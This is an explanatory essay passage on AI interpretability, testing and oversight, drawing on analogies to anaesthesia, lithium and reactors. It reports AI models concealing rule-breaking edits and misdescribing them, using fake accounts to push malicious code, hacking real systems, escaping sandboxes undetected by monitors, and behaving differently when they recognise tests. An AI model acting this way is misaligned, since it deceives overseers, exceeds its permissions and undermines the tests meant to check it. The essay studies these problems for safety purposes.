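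The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and two points hardly determine a curve. But it supports part of Naam's argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that real research is messier than benchmarks and that agents handle much shorter pieces of it. Naam adds that at an 80% success rate, the horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's chart would predict.

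Agents do worst on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Interpretability also requires this kind of judgement. A computer can count how often neuron 4e:55 fires for a pool table, but someone has to decide whether "V shape" is a good explanation or merely a label for unrelated things.

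Another METR experiment compared what agents and people achieve for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model after volunteers had already made 82 improvements. Human work costs roughly $2,500 per 1% gain in speed. With up to $10,000 to spend per attempt, the best two models gained about 1% and 1.5%, and some of the others gained nothing. The volunteer who maintains the project thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable but that many weren't very original. Developers have released stronger models since, so these results probably understate what agents can do now.

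The agents therefore mostly save time. They can already describe hundreds of thousands of neurons, which is more than any human team could manage. They have not yet shown that they can supply the ideas the field lacks, such as how to explain the eleven tangled neurons in ARC's third model. If they learn to, they may remove some practical barriers very quickly.

### A subject that keeps changing

Biologists have studied the same species of worm since the 1960s, and results published in 1986 still apply to it. AI developers, however, replace their models within months. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet in July 2025, 14 months after publishing a study of the model's features.

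Meanwhile, the models improve quickly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that models' time horizon, the length of the tasks they can manage, had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and about every 131 days since 2023. By November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that it was doubling about every 110 days. Over a year, these rates multiply the time horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 10 respectively. If researchers take 18 months to explain a model, then by the time they finish, the newest models will manage tasks about 32 times as long at the latest rate.

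Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned in April that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. The best models could do nearly all of its tasks, so it needed new, harder ones. The time horizon also doesn't measure how hard a model is to explain. A model that works for ten times as long may have the same number of neurons, and its longer work may consist of more steps of a familiar kind. Researchers have no agreed unit for progress in explanation either, as the confusion over Cammarata's 1.7% and 90% showed. So the claim that capabilities are improving faster than explanations is a judgement, though the evidence for it is strong. The tasks models could do grew from an hour's work to a day's in twenty months, and over roughly the same period the interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave up complete explanation as its main goal.

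How much the turnover matters depends on whether knowledge of one model applies to the next. Kästner and Crook expect much of it to apply, partly because developers increasingly use similar designs. They also argue that there are few efficient ways to do a hard task, so different networks that do it well should end up working alike. This second reason resembles Wentworth's argument that few circuits are workable for evolution because cells are noisy. The evidence is mixed. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with modern methods, the last layer went from almost wholly obscure to almost wholly clear, which suggests that a change in design can make earlier conclusions out of date. The methods seem to stay useful longer than the findings, since researchers still use descendants of the techniques that Wang and colleagues applied to GPT-2 Small.

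Model turnover is only a practical barrier. A retired model's weights can be kept, and a group could study one model for fifty years, as biologists have studied the worm *C. elegans*. They might learn a great deal about how such networks compute, but by then nobody would be using the model.

### AI that speeds up its own development

AI development may speed up further as AI takes over more of the research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because of help from AI. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company for the assessment, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with much of the assessment but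 said that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the research.

Outsiders can't judge the estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. In aviation, by contrast, Boeing and Douglas could learn from the Comet. An AI company that can explain its models well may have commercial reasons to keep the explanation secret. Amodei hoped that interpretability would give Anthropic a "unique advantage" in industries that need to explain their decisions, and he encouraged competitors to invest in it too.

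In June 2026 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL warned that human understanding of AI was falling behind. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up* reports two ways they say this happens. When AI systems design and refine other AI systems, people can see the results but find it harder to explain what produced them. And AI agents that communicate mainly with one another may drift away from language people can follow.

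The first danger is greater than it may seem. People can at least understand the code that trains a network now, but they could lose even this if AI agents write that code too and change it faster than anyone can review it. Horvitz and West sensibly recommend that systems which contribute to their own development also produce explanations that people can examine, but someone still has to check those explanations.

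According to TechRadar, Horvitz and West consider a partial understanding of AI useful if it helps people catch risks early. They don't ask for an understanding of every parameter. They also worry that people will "gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI" as it becomes part of daily life. Boilers kept exploding, so engineers were less tempted to lose interest in understanding them.

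### Amodei's race

In April 2025, Amodei described a race between interpretability and the intelligence of models. He wanted something like an MRI scan for AI that would probably reveal a model's tendency to deceive, seek power or give in to users who try to get round its safeguards. He bet that researchers would have it within five to ten years, but he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

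By Amodei's figures, the scan might come three to nine years late. He hoped that controls on exporting chips to China would give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability. Even using the whole lead would not close the gap. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* makes the same comparison, but attributes the figure of five to ten years to "AI companies", although the figure comes from Amodei's essay.

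Anthropic also set itself a nearer goal, that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. It is December 2026, so the company has either a few weeks or about a year left, depending on whether the deadline is the start or the end of 2027. The goal is hard to assess because nobody has a complete list of a model's problems, so researchers can't tell whether they have found most of them. The nearest substitute is an experiment Amodei describes, in which one team deliberately trained a flaw into a model and other teams looked for it. Several found it, some with the help of interpretability. Repeating this many times would give a detection rate for planted flaws, but flaws that arise on their own may be harder to find.

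Anthropic does not appear close to the goal. Its researchers had extracted about 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts, which would mean they had found about 3% of them. The graphs tracing Claude's answers gave satisfying insight for only a quarter of the prompts. In October 2026 Ball wrote that even the people behind the field's advances would not claim to be anywhere near a solution. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a post prompted by Amodei's essay, rejects its author's earlier belief that interpretability is a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards.

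Kästner and Crook suggest a different way to deal with the gap. Governments could require some explanation of a model before anyone uses it for something dangerous. If explaining the model takes a long time, the delay would help by giving slow political processes time to react. Somewhat like boiler codes for steam, the requirement would slow AI to the speed at which people learn about it. It would be harder to enforce than boiler codes, because an AI developer, unlike a boiler maker, could copy its product to another country in an afternoon.

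### When the first serious failure may be the last

Engineers learned most of what they know about boilers and aircraft from failures that left other people alive to investigate. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that engineers won't be able to learn about superhuman AI this way. They compare it to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach after launch. In August 1993, NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. With no wreckage to examine, the investigators could only settle on a most probable cause, a rupture in the propulsion system. NASA could build another probe, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI able to defeat humanity would leave nobody to try again.

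They also compare AI to a nuclear reactor, where things can go wrong faster than people can react and the margin for error is narrow. In a reactor, each generation of splitting atoms sets off the next. If each generation is $k$ times the size of the last, the power after $n$ generations is

$$P = P_0 k^n$$

Most neutrons trigger the next generation within about a ten-thousandth of a second. If all of them did, the power would multiply by about 22,000 in one second at $k = 1.001$. But about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium emerge several seconds late, and as long as $k$ stays below about 1.0065, the reaction cannot keep growing without them. At $k = 1.001$, the power therefore rises by only about 1% in the first second, which leaves time to insert the control rods.

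Reactors can be controlled because some neutrons are delayed. Physicists discovered these neutrons in 1939, three years before anyone ran a reactor, so they knew in advance how large the margin for control was. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI, such as how capable a model can become before its developers can no longer correct it. The reactor is thus a rare case in which people already had a piece of knowledge they needed before building the machine.

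Yudkowsky and Soares don't think AI is incomprehensible, as the essay about fire on their book's website clearly shows. Their objection is entirely about time and the number of attempts, and it would still apply if every barrier to understanding AI were practical rather than fundamental.

This argument assumes that earlier failures won't teach enough. AI models already fail often, and developers survive and learn from those failures. OpenAI reports that its research effort on safety and alignment grew by 77% from January to September 2026, and that growth picked up significantly after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a weak model's failures may be a poor guide to a stronger one, because the stronger model can do things the weaker one could not, including resisting correction. The Aloha 737's failure was informative because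 hundreds of other aircraft had the same kind of rivets. Whether a small failure of today's models is as informative about their successors depends on how similar their internal mechanisms are. Interpretability researchers can measure that similarity only for the few mechanisms they have found.

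## Whether a technology can be made safe without being understood

If explanations of AI models arrive late, people may have to manage without them, as doctors often have. In October 1846, the dentist William Morton put a patient to sleep with ether in a Boston hospital so that a surgeon could cut a growth from his neck. Within months surgeons in Europe were using ether too, though none of them knew how it worked.

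### Anaesthesia and lithium

Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton independently noticed that the better an anaesthetic dissolves in olive oil, the stronger it is. Most researchers took this to mean that anaesthetics act on the fatty membranes of nerve cells. In 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anaesthetics also interfere with a firefly protein, even when no fat is present. Biologists have since found several proteins in nerve cells that anaesthetics act on. Propofol, a common injected anaesthetic, strengthens the effect of GABA, a chemical that quietens neurons. Mice with one small change in a GABA receptor are much harder to anaesthetise with propofol. Ketamine mainly blocks a different receptor. Researchers still disagree about how these effects cause unconsciousness.

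Anaesthesia became far safer in the meantime. Henry Beecher and Donald Todd studied almost 600,000 anaesthetics given in ten American hospitals between 1948 and 1952, and found that anaesthesia was the main cause of death in one case in 2,680. In 2012 Daniel Bainbridge and colleagues combined 87 studies from around the world:

| Period | Deaths caused by anaesthesia alone, per million anaesthetics | Roughly one in |
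|---|---|---|
| Before the 1970s | 357 | 2,800 |
| 1970s and 1980s | 52 | 19,000 |
| 1990s and 2000s | 34 | 29,000 |

Rates fell even though surgeons were operating on sicker patients. This was partly because anaesthetists studied their mistakes. In 1978 the engineer Jeffrey Cooper and colleagues collected 359 preventable incidents and traced 82% of them to human error, such as picking up the wrong syringe or failing to notice a disconnected breathing tube. In the 1980s hospitals began using finger clips that measure the oxygen in a patient's blood and devices that detect carbon dioxide in the breath.

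It is hard to prove that the finger clip saves lives. A Danish trial randomly assigned 20,802 patients to have one or not. Staff noticed low oxygen 19 times as often in patients who had the clip, but the trial found no significant difference in deaths. At 34 deaths per million, fewer than one patient in the trial would be expected to die from anaesthesia, so it was much too small to show whether the clip prevents such deaths.

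Although anaesthetists can't say exactly how their drugs remove consciousness, they know a lot about how anaesthesia kills. They know that a patient who stops breathing runs out of oxygen within minutes, and they watch for it. They also know that some people inherit a fault that, under certain anaesthetics, makes their muscles release calcium uncontrollably and overheat. This reaction used to kill most people who had it, but a drug that blocks the release of calcium now saves nearly all of them if they get it in time.

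Lithium has a similar history. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade tried it on ten patients with mania in 1949, after seeing that it made guinea pigs quiet, probably because the dose was poisoning them. Later trials showed that it worked, without relying on any theory of how. In a 1970 trial, Danish psychiatrists took 84 patients who were stable on lithium and secretly switched 39 of them to dummy pills. Within five months, 21 of the 39 had relapsed, and none of the 45 who stayed on lithium had. If lithium made no difference, the chance of all 21 relapses falling in the dummy group would be about one in 500 million.

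Biologists now know that lithium blocks at least two enzymes in the brain, but not which of its effects relieve mania. An effective dose is close to a toxic one, so doctors regularly check the lithium level in patients' blood. Doctors also know that the kidneys handle lithium much as they handle sodium, so a normal dose can poison a dehydrated patient. Some patients develop kidney or thyroid trouble only after years of treatment, which a five-month trial could not have revealed.

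### The double-standard argument

A 2026 position paper, *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved*, uses lithium and anaesthesia to argue that people hold AI to a standard they apply to nothing else of comparable complexity. Employers choose people for high-stakes jobs based on their behaviour, without scanning their brains. On this view, both advocates and critics of mechanistic interpretability are wrong to treat mechanistic understanding as the goal.

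The paper also cites similarities between brains and AI models as a reason to judge them the same way. For example, limiting how much a model can write while it reasons makes it worse at multi-step problems but not at simple pattern matching. This held for four families of models, and people show a comparable effect when they have too much to keep in mind.

Its alternative is a proposed test called the Predictive Understanding Benchmark. Any method of studying a model could enter, whether or not it looks inside, and would compete to predict what the model will do under four sets of conditions of increasing difficulty. The hardest requirement is that the method also work on a different model. One suitable way to score predictions is the Brier score. If a method gives event $i$ a probability $p_i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score over $N$ events is

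$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A perfect forecaster scores 0. The score also rewards honesty. If an event's real probability is $q$, a forecast of $p$ has an expected score of

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

A pilot study tried the idea on a small Google model, Gemma-2-2B-IT, with two sets of factual questions. A linear probe of the model's activations scored 0.501 under conditions unlike those it was trained on, while predictions based on the model's outward behaviour scored 0.104. The paper describes 0.501 as chance. That fits Glenn Brier's original version of the score, which adds the errors for both outcomes, so that always saying 50% scores 0.5. With the formula above, always saying 50% scores 0.25, and 0.501 would be worse than chance. The behavioural predictions were typically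 off by about 23 percentage points on Brier's version, or 32 on the simpler one.

A probe finds a pattern that correlates with some behaviour but doesn't explain what produces it, so this result doesn't count against mechanistic explanation. Probes also don't always fail on unfamiliar material. Google DeepMind's probe for harmful requests remained nearly perfect on new kinds of prompt.

The choice of score can greatly change how forecasters rank. *ScoringBench* (2026) cites an experiment in which rankings by the Brier score and by another proper rule, the logarithmic score, had a correlation of only 0.15. The Brier score is especially poor at rewarding knowledge of rare disasters. If a model does something disastrous once in 10,000 tasks, a method that always gives disaster a probability of zero has an average Brier score of 0.0001, and one that always gives the true probability averages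 0.00009999. The logarithmic score would give the first method an infinite penalty the first time a disaster happened.

Supporters of mechanistic interpretability also care about prediction. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve another practical goal. The disagreement is mostly about whether good predictions on tested inputs are a reason to trust the model on untested ones.

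The charge of a double standard also depends on what one compares AI with. For the most critical aircraft software, regulators expect developers to trace every piece of code to a written requirement. If AI is more like a flight computer than a patient's brain, it would be a double standard to exempt AI from similar scrutiny.

### Reading and adjusting broad patterns

Some researchers look inside models without trying to trace mechanisms. Writing in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott compare this to meteorology, since forecasters don't follow every molecule of air. They recommend representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons. Anthropic's researchers used a simple form of it when they subtracted Claude Sonnet 4.5's pattern for "this is a test". Researchers can find a pattern for honesty in the same way, from a model's average activations in one layer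 on honest and dishonest statements:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{honest}} - \bar{h}_{\text{dishonest}}$$

To read the pattern in a new text with activations $h$, they multiply $h$ and $v$ neuron by neuron and add up the results. A high total suggests honesty. To adjust the model, they add some multiple $\alpha$ of the pattern while it runs:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha v$$

Hendrycks and Hiscott report using such methods to make models more honest and harder to attack, and to remove dangerous knowledge from them. They think developers can set safety goals at this level and check them directly.

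Anthropic has since found misbehaviour by reading broad patterns. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview inserted code that gave it permission to edit a file it wasn't supposed to touch. It then removed the evidence and described the removal as harmless tidying, which someone who read only that explanation might have believed. Patterns for "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active at the time, and a tool that translates activations into words produced the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection" for this step.

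But researchers have no mechanistic account to check such a translation against. Anthropic described a method of this kind in May 2026, and *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, by yogesh, quotes the company's admission that the translator is "fundamentally a black box". A fluent description could be wrong, so researchers need other evidence that the model was hiding something. In the case of the file, they could at least see what the model had done.

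A different problem with adjusting a model is that the right amount can vary with what the model is doing. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) borrows a measure from pharmacology, the dose at which a drug has half its full effect. It examines whether a measure of how well steering works in one setting can predict how much that dose shifts when the model acts as an agent. In the four cases studied, the predictions were always right about the direction of the shift, but their squared errors for its size were about 314 times as large as those from guessing the average. Four cases are too few to rule out the approach, but a developer who set the dose by testing a chatbot would have good reason to test again before turning it into an agent.

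### How much testing would be enough

If people can't explain a system, they can still run it for a long time and see whether it fails. The difficulty is how long they would need. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start with a program that receives $K$ inputs an hour and has a small probability $p$ of failing on each one. The failure rate is $\lambda = Kp$ per hour, and the chance of running for $T$ hours without a failure is very nearly

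$$e^{-\lambda T}$$

Suppose engineers want to be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, the usual target for critical aircraft systems. They have to run it without a failure for so long that a system failing at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of doing as well:

$$e^{-10^{-9}\,T} = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad T = \frac{\ln 20}{10^{-9}} \approx 3 \times 10^9 \text{ hours}$$

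Three billion hours is about 340,000 years for one unit, or 34 years for 10,000 units running at once. The target isn't excessive. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, according to *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), and each aircraft has many critical systems.

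Littlewood and Strigini approach the problem from the observer's beliefs. For someone who starts out with no idea how reliable a program is, the chance that it will run for another $t$ hours after $t_0$ hours without a failure is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After running for 1,000 hours without failure, a program has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. Anyone who concludes from a short test that it will last for a billion hours must already have believed it was nearly that reliable.

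A developer's past successes add only limited evidence that its next system will be safe. If all $n$ systems built with a method have been safe, and there is no other reason to trust the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will be safe at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, that is 11/12, so the chance of failure is still about 8%.

Fixing faults as they appear gives diminishing returns, because the faults that show up most often get fixed first. In one military system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, reaching 130 failures took nearly 12 times as much testing as reaching 40, but the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. In some other large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

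Medicine can rely on experience because it accepts much higher risks. By the same formula, about 88,000 anaesthetics without a death would show that the death rate is below 34 per million, and a large country gives that many in days.

The number of hours may also be less of an obstacle for AI than for aircraft. A company could run a million copies of a model and accumulate three billion hours in about four months, but it would need a way to notice failures. Butler and Finelli point out that testers must decide whether each output is correct, which can take longer than producing it. Checking a day's work by an agent rewriting a company's software is harder than checking a program that adds numbers. If the company changed the model to fix a fault, it would also have to start counting hours again, unless it had another reason to think that the fix had introduced no new fault.

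All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini said there was no way to test a program in one environment and calculate how reliable it would be in another. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) similarly explains that predicting a model's future errors from its benchmark score requires assumptions, for example that future cases will come from the same source as the test cases.

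From 1957, thalidomide's makers sold it as an unusually safe sedative, but they had not tested whether it harmed a developing foetus. About 10,000 babies were born with severe defects, often missing limbs. Doctors in Germany and Australia noticed the pattern, and the company withdrew the drug in Germany in 1961, decades before anyone worked out how it caused the defects. So people could stop the harm without understanding the mechanism, but they discovered the harm only after babies had been injured.

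### Models that recognise tests

Some AI models behave differently when they think someone is testing them, whereas a drug has the same effect inside and outside a trial. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute tested models before release and found that several properties that make them easy to monitor were weakening (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, in 96% of the runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

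In the worst case, a model would behave well whenever it considered that it might be in a test, and would never consider this in real use. Then only 4% of the testing would provide any information about real use, and the three billion hours would become 75 billion. The real situation is probably better, because considering a possibility is different from believing it or acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter measure from Anthropic's audits of the same model. In 43% of transcripts, evidence from inside the model suggested that it treated the situation as a test and that this affected a choice of some importance. cheema objects that Anthropic didn't report whether the effect made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

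A technology can sometimes be made safe without being understood, but not always. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, trained two models not to take covert actions such as lying or secretly breaking rules. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the other. But the training also made the models mention more often that they might be in a test. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, covert actions increased when the researchers removed such remarks from the models' reasoning and decreased when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models thought they were being tested.

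A later OpenAI study found the opposite. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real programming work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Their guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered most. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick.

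The test could still help a developer choose between models, even though it gave the wrong failure rate. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use.

Models can also mistake reality for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told Claude models they were in a simulation with no internet access. A setup mistake had connected the models to the real internet, and they broke into other organisations' systems.

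Behaviour alone may not show why a model has improved. During AISI's testing, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models knew they were being tested. Both explanations predict good behaviour in the test, so to tell them apart, researchers have to make the test indistinguishable from real use, look inside the model, or wait to see how it behaves in real use.

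Waiting to see whether problems appear has worked for other products. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the difference by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board, and didn't need to read the software. The delay in finding the problem was harmful but survivable.

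The equivalent for AI is to monitor models in use and stop them before they do damage, as an anaesthetist monitors a patient. But a model may be able to hide what it is doing, whereas a patient in trouble can't make their oxygen level look normal. In one of AISI's simulations, models tried to break out of a restricted environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest environment, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

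### Are drugs and employees fair comparisons?

The comparison with drugs is fair for some kinds of AI. A model that reads chest X-rays does one job, affects one patient at a time and can go through a randomised trial. If the model stays the same after the trial, doctors can trust the trial's result in hospitals with similar patients and equipment. They can also keep comparing the model's answers with what happens to patients. Insisting on a complete mechanistic explanation before using such a model could lead to avoidable deaths, as it would have with anaesthesia.

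A general-purpose agent is harder to compare with a drug. People use it for tasks that no trial included, its developer replaces it within months, and a single error could affect far more than one person.

Employees are a closer match because they also do varied work and can deceive. They can't fully explain themselves either. Hendrycks and Hiscott give the example of a driver who can't say why they chose one parking space over the next. But an employer knows a lot about people in general, including what tempts them and how they behave when tired. Someone who has driven safely on ordinary roads will not lose track of the road because there is no grass beside it, as Pomerleau's network did on the bridge.

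Judging people by their behaviour also fails sometimes. In its account of its anti-deception training, OpenAI compares a scheming model to a stock trader who breaks the law and covers it up well enough to look honest. Nick Leeson was such a trader at Barings, a British bank. He reported large profits while hiding his losses in a secret account, and by the time his employers found out in 1995, he had lost £827 million and ruined the bank. Banks limit this danger by separating the people who make trades from those who check them. But an AI model's checker may be a copy of the same model, which is likely to share its flaws.

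Employers don't use brain scans to detect dishonesty in employees because no scan does this reliably, so we can infer less about principle from the absence of scans than the position paper suggests. American intelligence agencies give applicants lie-detector tests even though scientists doubt that the tests work well, so the agencies would presumably welcome a better test.

Kästner and Crook hold that safety requires understanding how a trained AI system works as a whole. The history of medicine suggests that this requirement is too strict for an AI system that reads X-rays. It is more reasonable for an agent that can recognise a test, because the agent's good behaviour may depend on recognising that it is being tested.
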